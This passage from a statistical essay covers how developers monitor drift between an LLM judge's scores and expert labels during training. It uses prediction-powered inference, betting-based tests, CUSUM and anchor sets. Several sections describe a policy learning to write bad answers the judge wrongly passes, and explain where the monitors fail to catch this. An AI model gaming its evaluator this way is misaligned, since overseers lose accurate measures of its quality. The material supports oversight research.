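This gives Chen and colleagues' rule for planning a study, which is that using the scores reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. Equivalently, *n* labels combined with the scores give about the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels alone. The table applies the rule to 200 labels at a pass rate of 66%. The last column shows the untuned estimate, assuming the same spread of scores as above.

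| Correlation | Labels saved | 200 labels do the work of | Margin of error (points) | Untuned, 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 | ±6.6 | 134 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 | ±6.3 | 187 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 | ±5.7 | 253 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 392 | ±4.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 | ±2.9 | 870 |

Because the correlation is squared, a judge that correlates only moderately with human ratings saves few of them. Gao and colleagues checked the rule on six translation datasets with complete human ratings. For each of 25 to 35 automatic metrics, they counted how many human ratings it saved when comparing systems at 80% statistical power. The correlation between these savings and the average squared correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the datasets.

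For drift, the developer needs the difference between two checkpoints *s* and *t*. If the samples are independent, Chen and colleagues' formula for the labels needed at each checkpoint is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left[\sigma_s^2(1-\rho_s^2)+\sigma_t^2(1-\rho_t^2)\right].$$

Detecting a 5-point change with 80% power, at pass rates near 50%, took about 1,570 labels per checkpoint without the scores. It takes about 800 if the correlation is 0.7 at both checkpoints, and about 1,110 if it is 0.7 at the first and 0.3 at the second. With only 200 labels at each, the chance of detecting a 9-point change is 44% without the scores, 71% if both correlations are 0.7, and 57% if the second is 0.3. (These figures are for one comparison planned in advance. Testing at every checkpoint needs a stricter threshold.)

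If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the number of labels saved depends on the correlation between the change in gold label and the change in proxy score on each prompt. This can be much lower than the correlation between labels and scores for a single checkpoint. In the translation data, the correlation between metrics and human ratings averaged 0.27 to 0.43 for a single system's outputs, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two systems. A correlation of 0.25 reduces the number of labels needed by about 6%. Using the same source texts for both systems still helped, because using different ones raised the variance of the prediction-powered comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

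### What optimization does to the correlation

Training against the judge can reduce its correlation with the experts, because the policy learns to write bad answers that the judge passes. Suppose the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and experts accept 65% of answers at both an early and a late checkpoint. Early on, the judge passes 90% of the good answers and rejects 80% of the bad ones. Its pass rate is 65.5%, so the gap is half a point, and the correlation is 0.70. By the late checkpoint, the judge still passes 90% of the good answers but rejects only 35% of the bad ones. Its pass rate has risen to 81%, the gap is 16 points, and the correlation has fallen to 0.31.

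In this example, the same change in the policy widens the gap and cuts the saving from 49% to 9%. Before the change, 200 labels combined with the scores gave the same precision as nearly 400 labels alone. After it, they give the same precision as about 220. A developer who had relied on the early saving to halve the number of labels would have 100 labels, equivalent to 110 without the scores, and a margin of error of about ±9 points. Choosing a number of labels that would be enough without the scores, and treating any saving as extra precision, is safer.

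The numbers are illustrative. The gap and the correlation need not move together. If a judge starts adding 0.1 to every score, the gap widens by 0.1 but the correlation doesn't change, so a stable correlation is not evidence that the gap is stable. A sharp fall in the correlation is still a useful warning, and the developer can compute the correlation from labels it already has. With 200 labels, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.77 for a correlation of 0.7, and roughly 0.17 to 0.42 for a correlation of 0.3.

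### Why each checkpoint needs its own labels

Reusing an old correction assumes that the gap has not drifted, which is what the check is meant to test. At checkpoint 5, the estimated gap was 0.05. If the developer subtracted that from checkpoint 10's average score of 0.80, the estimated pass rate would be 75%, although experts accept only about 65%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go when a judge compares two models. Fiedler had judge models grade answers to exam questions with known solutions, then scored each judge by the share of right answers it passed plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1. A judge that guesses scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's.

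The model that was harder to judge was better by 4.8 points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models made the estimate worse, putting it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put it ahead, by 14.9 points, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points narrowly missed the true value.

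Fiedler compared two different models, and neighboring checkpoints of one policy are probably more alike. But training creates a stronger pressure for the judge's error rates to change, because it rewards the policy for answers that the judge wrongly passes.

The weight *λ* matters less than the correction. A developer can estimate *λ* from the previous checkpoint's labels and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as the correction uses new labels. An outdated weight only reduces precision. If the developer kept *λ* at 1.0 after the correlation had fallen to 0.3, 200 labels would give the precision of 187.

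### Rare failures

The scores help much less with rare failures. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the correlation from the failure rate and the flagger's two error rates. Take the flagger that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. If 0.1% of outputs fail, the covariance between flag and failure is about 0.00089, the variance of the flags is 0.0108 and the variance of the failures is 0.0010. The squared correlation is

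$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.00089^2}{0.0108 \times 0.0010} \approx 0.07 ,$$

so the flagger saves about 7% of the labels, even though it is right about 99% of outputs. The problem is false alarms, which outnumber the real failures it catches by 11 to 1. If it wrongly flagged only 1 good output in 10,000, it would save 81%.

Using the same classifier to choose what experts read gave a sixfold gain, so when failures are rare, a classifier is much more useful for selecting what to label than for adjusting the estimate afterwards.

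### A limit for judges no better than the policy

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many gold labels a judge can save. When gold labels and judge verdicts are both yes-or-no and outputs are sampled at random, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, so a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but no more often than the policy's answers are right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many outputs it scores.

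A short argument shows where the factor of two comes from. Let *b* be the share of the policy's answers that experts accept.

1. Take the answers to which the judge gave the same verdict, and let *v* be the share of them that experts accept. The experts' verdicts within this group have a variance of $v(1-v)$. This is at least half of the smaller of *v* and $1-v$, because the larger one is at least one half.
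2. The smaller of *v* and $1-v$ is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve by guessing a single expert verdict for the whole group. Averaged over both groups, the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least half the lowest error rate achievable with the judge's help.
3. If the judge agrees with experts no more often than *b*, its help is worthless for guessing. Always guessing "acceptable" does at least as well, with an error rate of $1-b$. The unexplained variance is then at least $(1-b)/2$.
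4. The total variance is $b(1-b)$, so the unexplained share, $1-\rho^2$, is at least $1/(2b)$. As *b* cannot exceed 1, this is at least one half.

The argument limits the gain to 2*b*, where *b* is the share of answers that experts accept, so the limit is stricter than 2 for a policy that often fails. If experts accept 66% of the answers and the judge agrees with them no more than 66% of the time, 200 labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate at most as precise as 264 labels alone would.

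The judge in the early-checkpoint example agrees with experts on about 87% of answers, while 65% of the policy's answers pass, so this limit does not apply. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the policy, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/*ε*, so a judge with half the policy's error rate could at best cut the labels to a quarter. A judge can also do better where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. But if the judge stays the same while the policy improves, the limit tightens during training.

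Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for real judges on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gain was below two, often far below, except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot answers, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict always increased the gain on MMLU, but it stayed below two for models about as strong as the judge and slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge.

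Developers often report their judges' rate of agreement with experts, but this rate is a poor guide to how many expert labels a judge saves or whether the gap is drifting. If experts accept 90% of answers and a judge passes a random 90%, they agree 82% of the time and the average gap is zero, but the correlation is also zero and the judge saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate the pass rate by as much as 15 points, so the gap could change by up to 30 points while agreement stayed at 85%.

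### The price of tuning on few labels

In practice, the developer has to estimate *λ* from the labels, and often from the same ones that go into the correction. Mani and colleagues worked out what this costs. For normally distributed data and a very large pool, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}} .$$

The threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. Below the threshold, the error in estimating *λ* adds more variance than the scores remove.

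Reusing the labels also makes the confidence interval too narrow. The usual formula treats the estimated *λ* as fixed, so its variance estimate is always smaller than the one from the labels alone, even if the scores are pure noise. In a test on protein data, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, intervals based on 20 labels contained the true average only 87% of the time. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated comparisons with 20 labels, where a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of up to 12%.

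The standard remedy is to split the labels in half, estimate *λ* on each half, apply it to the other and average the two results. This removes the bias but raises the thresholds to 0.10 for 200 labels and 0.35 for 20. For comparisons, Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and recalculates the whole estimate each time. The test kept false alarms close to 5% even with 20 labels, but it had somewhat less power. It also requires the differences to be symmetric around their average.

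Splitting the labels loses little precision in a spot check with 200 labels. By Mani and colleagues' formula, at a correlation of 0.3, the 200 labels are equivalent to about 217 with splitting and 220 without it. The loss matters more if the developer divides the labels among ten topics and tunes a separate weight for each.

### Stratified, filtered and active versions

Researchers have tried to get more out of the scores in three ways. One is stratified PPI, which estimates a separate correction and weight in each stratum. This helps if the judge is reliable on some topics and not on others. Dorner and colleagues report that in earlier work on evaluating language models, including work on a stratified method, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled. Their own tests suggest that, for models as strong as the judge, stratified PPI rarely beats ordinary stratified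 sampling by more than a factor of two. If the strata are bands of the proxy score, the gain should be smaller, because the bands already account for most of what the score can predict.

*Filtered* PPI uses the scores only where they are informative. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the prediction falls and then rises as the true value increases. The correlation over the whole range is zero, so the best *λ* is zero and PPI++ does not reduce the variance. Using the predictions only in the upper half of the range reduces it by up to 16%, depending on how noisy the labels are. Xu and Sun also report savings in an application to language model evaluation.

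An over-optimized judge could produce a similar pattern if quality rises with the score up to a point and then falls among the highest-scoring outputs. Another remedy is to replace each score with the average gold label of outputs with that score. Chen and colleagues note that this is the best possible use of the score when estimating an average. However, the developer has to estimate the average label at each score from the labeled sample, and 200 labels may cover few of the highest-scoring outputs.

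*Active* inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, changes which outputs experts label. Each output gets its own chance of selection $\pi_i$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(H_i-P_i)\right],$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if experts label output *i* and 0 otherwise. In theory, the best $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs like *i*. The developer doesn't know that size, so it relies on a model's uncertainty instead.

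In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) found that uncertainty-based selection gained little. Zrnic and Candès had used an equal mix of uncertainty-based selection and a constant rate. When Sfyraki and Wang reran Zrnic and Candès's public code on an election survey with different mixes, a constant rate alone gave slightly narrower intervals. The constant rate also did about as well or better on politeness ratings, wine ratings and a synthetic dataset. Their theory covers only selection rules that ignore the output being considered, so it doesn't prove that uncertainty can never help. The experiments show that a plausible measure of uncertainty may not be accurate enough to be useful.

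Both approaches beat a baseline that never updated its prediction model. They retrained the model as labels arrived, always predicting each label before training on it. Each label can therefore be used to measure the model's error and then to help improve the model, without biasing the estimate.

Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report better results from active selection in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. For each output, their method chooses whether to consult a cheap predictor, an expensive one or both, and it selects outputs for labeling according to the expected remaining error. One of their tests estimated how often AI-written hospital discharge summaries matched the patient's laboratory records. The method could produce narrower intervals than a single predictor did, and the improvement depended on the predictors' costs and errors and on the labeling budget.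 But the method first needs a fully labeled set of outputs to learn where the predictors go wrong, and the budgets in the comparison exclude those labels. A developer tracking a changing policy would have to renew that set during the run.

Selecting outputs for a spot check by the judge's uncertainty would rarely pick the answers that the judge is confidently wrong about, which is also the weakness of dividing labels among score bands by its confidence. Any such answer that was picked would count heavily because its $\pi_i$ is small, so without a minimum selection rate the margin of error could be wider than that of a simple random sample.

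## Testing for drift again and again during a run

Most sample-size formulas assume a single planned comparison. A developer who tests for drift at each of 20 checkpoints gives chance 20 opportunities to raise a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run without drift is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the planned tests and leaves 0.25% for each. With 200 labels per checkpoint, this stricter standard cuts the chance of detecting a 9-point drift in a single comparison from 44% to 11%.

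The developer also has to know the number of tests in advance, which is hard if the timing of the checks depends on how training goes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examined a new checkpoint whenever the reward had risen by a set amount since the last one examined. In two of its training environments, this rule picked between 5 and 11 intermediate checkpoints per run. The paper studied how hacking develops and did not test for drift, but a developer who timed spot checks this way would not know in advance how many ways to divide the 5%.

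### Betting that the gap is too large

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that stays valid however many times the data are checked. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) explain the idea as a game in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a hypothesis, here that the proxy–gold gap is within tolerance. Each new label multiplies the bettor's wealth by some factor. The rules ensure that wealth does not grow on average while the hypothesis is true, so high wealth is evidence against it.

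Suppose experts label only answers that the judge passed with a score of 1. The gap on those answers is then the share that experts reject. The developer tolerates a gap of 2% and wants to notice a rise to 6%. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses the factor

$$1+\lambda(L-\tau),$$

where *L* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, *τ* is the tolerated failure rate and *λ* is the size of the bet. With *λ* at about 2.04, each failure multiplies wealth by 3 and each pass multiplies it by 0.96 (0.959, more exactly). If 2% of answers fail, the average factor is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average.

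If 6% fail, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of

$$0.06\ln 3+0.94\ln 0.959 \approx 0.0267$$

per label. Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes about ln 20 / 0.0267 = 112 labels on average. (The real average is about 15 labels higher, because the last failure usually carries wealth past 20.)

The developer can raise the alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 because, by Ville's inequality, the chance of wealth *ever* reaching 20 is at most 5% if the gap is within tolerance. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, which happens with probability *p*. The bettor's average wealth is then at least 20*p*. But no stopping plan can raise the average above the starting wealth of 1 in a game that does not favor the bettor, so *p* is at most 5%. This limit on false alarms holds even if the developer checks the result after every label, stops early, or buys more labels when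 the result is unclear.

The factors 3 and 0.96 come from comparing a failure rate of 6% with one of 2%. A failure is three times as likely at 6%, and a pass is 0.94/0.98 times as likely. The bet works best if the true rate is 6%. At a true rate of 4%, its wealth takes about 760 labels to reach 20, while a bet designed for 4% would take about 380. At 3% its wealth usually shrinks, even though the gap exceeds the tolerance. The developer can protect against a bad guess by splitting the initial wealth among bets of several sizes, or by adjusting the size as labels arrive. Each adjustment may use only past labels, because a bettor who knew the next label could always win.

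For proxy scores between 0 and 1, the same method works with the factor $1+\lambda(P_i-H_i-g)$, where *g* is the tolerated gap and *λ* is small enough that the factor never turns negative. A *confidence sequence* comes from running one such game for every possible value of a fixed gap and keeping the values for which wealth is still below 20. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, use this construction for intervals that, with 95% probability, contain the true value at every moment. An ordinary 95% interval has this coverage only at one planned look.

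### Changes that start late in the run

A bet that starts at checkpoint 1 loses wealth as long as nothing is wrong. At a failure rate of 2%, 200 labels typically divide wealth by more than 40. After ten stable checkpoints, the bettor has almost nothing left. If the failure rate then jumps to 6%, the bettor needs about 1,520 more labels, or nearly eight checkpoints, to reach a wealth of 20.

Change-point methods solve this by asking when a change might have begun. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". In the version that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build from e-values, it follows the rule

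$$M_n = L_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1},\,1),$$

where $L_n$ is now the factor from label *n*. Whenever wealth has fallen below 1, the bettor starts the next round with 1 again. $M_n$ is therefore the wealth of the most successful bet among all possible starting points. The starting point of that bet is an estimate of when the change began, so it also suggests which saved checkpoints the developer should inspect. A related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, adds up the wealth from all starting points. At the same alarm threshold it never reacts later than CUSUM.

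With so many starting points, the bettor has many chances to get lucky, so a threshold of 20 is far too low. Shin and colleagues prove that with a threshold of *A*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *A* labels. This is a weak guarantee for a single run, because even with *A* at 4,000, a stable run of 20 checkpoints could still have a substantial chance of a false alarm. Cao shows that the chance of a false alarm within *m* labels is at most *m*/*A*, so limiting it to 5% over 4,000 labels requires a threshold of 80,000.

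The developer can get the same 5% limit by splitting the initial wealth of 1 equally among 20 bets and starting one at each checkpoint. This adapts a remark by Shin and colleagues. A bet that starts at the right checkpoint must multiply its stake of 1/20 by 400 for the total to reach 20. The table gives approximate delays for a jump from 2% to 6% after ten stable checkpoints.

| Method | Threshold | Limit on false alarms | Labels needed to detect the jump |
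|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | 20 | 5% chance, however long the run | 1,520 |
| CUSUM | 4,000 | at least 4,000 labels to the first, on average | 310 |
| CUSUM | 80,000 | 5% chance in 4,000 labels | 420 |
| One bet per checkpoint | 20 | 5% chance in 20 checkpoints | 220 |

Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. In this example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 86 labels to the delay. In a run without a fixed end, the developer would have to give later bets ever smaller stakes to keep the total at 1. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of how late the change comes.

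When the jump is large, betting is only modestly better than a fixed schedule of ordinary tests. Suppose the developer raises the alarm whenever experts reject at least 11 of the 200 answers at a checkpoint. If the rejection rate stays at the tolerated 2%, the chance of a false alarm over 20 checkpoints is also about 5%. This rule detects a jump to 6% at the first affected checkpoint 66% of the time, and detection takes about 300 labels on average. But after a rise to 4%, each checkpoint has only an 18% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes about five and a half checkpoints on average. Bets designed for 4%, with a new one starting at each checkpoint, take just under four because they combine evidence across checkpoints.

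Page–Hinkley is an older method in the same family. It adds up how far each observation exceeds the expected average plus a small allowance, and signals drift when the total has risen by a set amount above its lowest point. The developer usually needs examples of stable data to choose that amount, but a training run provides few because the policy keeps changing.

### Adding the outputs that nobody labeled

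Csillag and colleagues also bring the judge's scores for unlabeled outputs into the game, using the same correction as prediction-powered inference. For output *i*, let $e_i(H_i)$ be the factor that the expert label would give and $e_i(P_i)$ the factor that the judge's score would give. If $\pi_i$ is the output's chance of getting an expert label and $\xi_i$ marks whether it got one, as in active inference, the combined factor is

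$$e_i(P_i)+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\bigl[e_i(H_i)-e_i(P_i)\bigr].$$

On average this equals the factor from the expert label, so the false-alarm limit holds however bad the judge is.

The method requires small bets when labels are scarce. To keep wealth from going negative, the smallest possible factor must be at least $1-\pi_i$ times the largest. With 200 labels for 100,000 answers, the smallest must be at least 99.8% of the largest. The factors of 3 and 0.96 are too far apart, so the bet has to shrink to about a thousandth of its size. Each expert correction is multiplied by 500. At the largest bet allowed, one failure that the judge missed roughly doubles the bettor's wealth, but one good answer that the judge rejected reduces it to zero, so in practice the developer would bet less.

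Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that identifies types of forest cover, using labels for about 0.5% of its predictions. They corrupted the labels more and more over time to make the error rate rise. The combined test raised the alarm much earlier than a test on the labels alone. A test that treated the predictions as labels raised the alarm even earlier, but it did so before the error rate had passed the tolerated level.

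*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence bounds instead of direct bets. The method calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment and a lower bound on its average error rate since then. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. The upper bound accounts for uncertainty in the baseline, which a developer also faces when comparing a checkpoint with an earlier one.

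In a test on a small question-answering model, the questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. With one label per step, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding 15 unlabeled answers per step moved it up to about step 500. The gain depended on which model supplied the predictions. With a fixed weight on the predictions, the alarm came at step 528 for the weakest predictor and step 461 for the strongest. Adjusting the weight based on past data moved these alarms up to steps 509 and 450.

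The average gap since the start of a run is slow to show a late change. If the gap is 0.05 for ten checkpoints, then jumps to 0.14 and stays there, the average takes 13 more checkpoints to pass 0.10. A training run needs a method that can drop the early checkpoints, such as CUSUM or starting a new bet at each checkpoint.

Tenzer and colleagues bet directly on predictions for unlabeled data. Their test can gain power even from inaccurate predictions, but its limit on false alarms holds only under one of two assumptions. For a judge, the first assumption is that the scores of good answers and the scores of bad answers each keep the same distribution while the share of good answers changes. The second is that the overall distribution of scores stays the same. Training against the judge breaks both assumptions, because the policy learns to get higher scores and may do so by finding bad answers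 that the judge passes.

### Letting unlabeled outputs decide when to buy labels

Cheap information can also tell the developer when to ask for labels. Cao studies a monitor that sees every input to a deployed model for free but has to pay for each label. If it buys one label in every 100 rounds, a change that comes just after a label goes unseen for the next 99 rounds. For small label budgets, Cao proves that any rule that decides when to buy labels only from past labels has a worst-case delay of at least about

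$$\frac{\ln A}{h}+\frac{1}{b}$$

rounds. Here *b* is the share of rounds the monitor can afford to label while all is well, and *h* is the evidence gained per label, 0.0267 in the betting example. If a harmful change also shifts the inputs, the monitor can use that shift as a signal to start labeling everything, which removes the wait of 1/*b*. The alarm itself still depends only on labels, because a shift in the inputs may be harmless.

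Cao tested this on two prediction tasks with census data, at label budgets between 0.2% and 1%. When the inputs shifted, the best label-only rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect the change as the rule based on inputs. When errors rose without any shift in the inputs, the input-based rule did badly. On one task, with a budget of 0.2%, it missed the change in all 500 runs. Adding a fallback that used past labels reduced the misses to 49. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, found the same problem in fraud detection, where monitoring without labels could not detect a change that did not affect the inputs.

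The monitor requested many labels even when a shift was harmless. When Cao moved a model trained on Californians to data from Washington, DC, its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but the shift in inputs made the monitor request over 99% of the labels.

A developer could monitor the length, wording and proxy scores of a policy's outputs, and order an extra spot check if they change abruptly. But these features also change throughout a successful training run, so a trigger calibrated on a stable period would probably fire at almost every checkpoint. The developer would need to set the trigger to fire only on unusually fast change, and put a firm upper limit on the number of labels.

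### When the judge changes

A falling score can mean that the outputs got worse or that the judge became stricter. A change in the judge is easy to miss if it is a commercial model that its provider can update, or if somebody edits its instructions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell the two causes apart for AI products already in use.

In Li's design, a cheap judge scores every response and a strong judge scores a random share of them, 30% in the main experiments. Prediction-powered bets test whether the strong judge's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. Each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, has its own bet. A second set of bets checks the strong judge for changes, using an *anchor set* of 200 responses that people rated before monitoring began. After every five new responses, the current strong judge rescores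 a randomly chosen anchor. These bets test whether the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings has moved from its starting value. A decline in the product cannot alter the anchors or their ratings, so only a change in the judge can move that difference. Rescoring an anchor requires another call to the judge but no new human label.

If the anchor bets raise an alarm, the verdict is judge drift, unless the main alarm came more than *W* responses earlier. If the main bets raise an alarm and no anchor alarm follows within *W* responses, the verdict is system drift, meaning that the product got worse. The wait is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the main alarm first.

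Li tested the method on chatbot responses and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 60 streams per condition. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. One comparison was a rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice and which tests the recent average at the 5% level after every new observation. When nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of chatbot streams and 67% of summary streams. The anchor bets raised a false alarm in 3% of streams, against a limit of 10%.

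Li tested a real version change by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor bets detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot responses (97% in a separate comparison of methods) and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The median delay on chatbot responses was 498 items, or about 100 anchor scorings. With only 50 anchors and one scoring every 20 items, the bets detected the change in just 4 of 60 runs. A Page–Hinkley test that Li had calibrated on 60 stable streams had a false-alarm rate of 8%, but it detected the version change only 8% of the time.

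The method never wrongly attributed the version change to the product, but this was an easy test because the new judge was more lenient and the main bets only look for falling scores. A stricter set of instructions for the original judge was a harder test because it lowered most scores for chatbot responses by 0.04 to 0.15. With *W* at 50, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs. With *W* at 300, it did so in 10, and in none on summaries, where the scores fell further. Widening *W* also delayed the verdict. In half of these runs, the product had got worse as well. The method is designed to report judge drift even then, because the main alarm is unreliable while the judge is changing.

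When only the product got worse, the main bets detected it in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 56 of 60 on summaries. Li had made it worse in one topic, with poor responses that the cheap judge overrated. When Li pooled all topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline of this kind, even when the strong judge scored 30% of responses. With a separate bet for each topic, it detected the decline in half the runs when the strong judge scored 20% of responses and in about 72% when it scored 30%. Using separate bets for the 30 combinations of topic and quality raises the alarm threshold from 10 to 300, but that is a much smaller problem than missing the drift. The anchor bets did pool their topics, so they could miss a change in a judge that affected only programming questions, for example.

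Anchors also need to cover the full range of quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations but more lenient on strong ones by 0.43. These shifts largely canceled, so the average across a general pool of proposals moved by only 0.11. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each.

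These changes call for different responses, and a developer can't tell them apart from an average score alone. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors of known quality before the developer adopts a new judge. If most scores fall on one value, or good and flawed anchors get similar scores, the developer should not use the new judge. If the ranking of the anchors has changed more than it does when the same version scores them twice, the developer should score the old outputs again. If only the average has moved, recalibrating the scale may be enough. Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing much of their data, though the audit's results were also sensible for two later pairs of judges.

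### From deployed products to training runs

The false-alarm limits still hold when the policy changes during training, and in Cao's version the changes can even depend on earlier labels. The limits require that, given everything that has happened so far, the expected failure rate of the next sampled output is within tolerance. The policy can therefore change at every step, as long as experts label a random sample of each checkpoint's outputs.

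The delays are less likely to apply to training, because most of these calculations assume a sudden jump, whereas the gap may widen a little at each checkpoint. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% by half a point per checkpoint, and at each checkpoint the developer starts a new bet designed for a 6% failure rate. The bets typically lose wealth until the failure rate passes 3.65%. The alarm then comes during the sixth checkpoint of the rise, when 5% of the sampled answers fail and experts have labeled over 1,000 answers since the rise began. The same bets would detect a sudden jump to 6% after about 220 labeled answers.

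Anchors have a more basic limitation in training. The policy can learn to write bad answers that the judge accepts, even if the judge itself doesn't change. The judge's scores on the anchors then stay the same, because the anchors are old answers. Its scores on the new answers rise, so a monitor that looks for falling scores doesn't raise an alarm either. Li's method would detect no drift during severe overoptimization. The method assumes the strong judge is correct until its scores on the anchors change, so it can't replace new expert labels on the current policy's answers.

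When the developer revises the judge or refits the reward model during a run, anchors still show how far the scale has moved. Like other labels used for measurement, they must not be used in the revision. The developer should also add expert-labeled answers from recent checkpoints, so that the set includes the kinds of answers the policy now writes. Asking experts to regrade a few old anchors without seeing the earlier grades would also show whether the experts have become stricter.

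None of these studies monitored a policy during training. Li inserted poor responses, Zhang and colleagues switched to harder questions, and Csillag and colleagues corrupted labels. These changes did not depend on the judge's mistakes. Training constantly pushes a policy toward responses that exploit those mistakes, so a developer can't use tests on deployed streams to estimate how long detection would take during training.

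## Why the highest-scoring outputs show the largest gap

Outputs that a judge overrates tend to be among those it scores highest, which are also the ones training tends to reinforce. A developer with few labels could therefore have experts read the highest-scoring outputs first. This finds errors quickly, but the result is easy to misread, because the outputs that any noisy judge scores highest can show a gap even when neither the policy nor the judge has changed.

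### Selecting on the error

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

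Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) calls this *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting on a proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the goal. The paper treats it as one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise and concludes that no inexact measure can avoid the effect.

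To see how large it is, write the proxy score as $P = H + X$, where *H* is true quality as experts would judge it and *X* is the judge's error. Suppose both are normally distributed, independent and zero on average, with standard deviations $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_X$. The covariance of *H* and *P* is then $\sigma_H^2$, because the error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of *P* is $\sigma_H^2+\sigma_X^2$. For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

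$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid P=p] = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_X^2}\,p .$$

When true quality and the judge's error have equal variances, expected true quality is half the proxy score. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, in units of the standard deviation of true quality, and the top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above its mean. The top 1% of outputs therefore have an average score of 3.77 and an average true quality of 1.88, a gap of about 1.9. The gap is 1.2 for the top 10%, 2.4 for the top 0.1%, and zero over all outputs. These gaps occur even though the judge is reasonably good, with scores that have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality.

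Regressional Goodhart is fairly harmless on its own. The top 1% of outputs are much better than average, though by less than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In this example, halving every score would remove the gap in every slice. But it would not change the order of the scores, and the right correction changes if the policy's outputs become more or less varied.

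### Best-of-n selection

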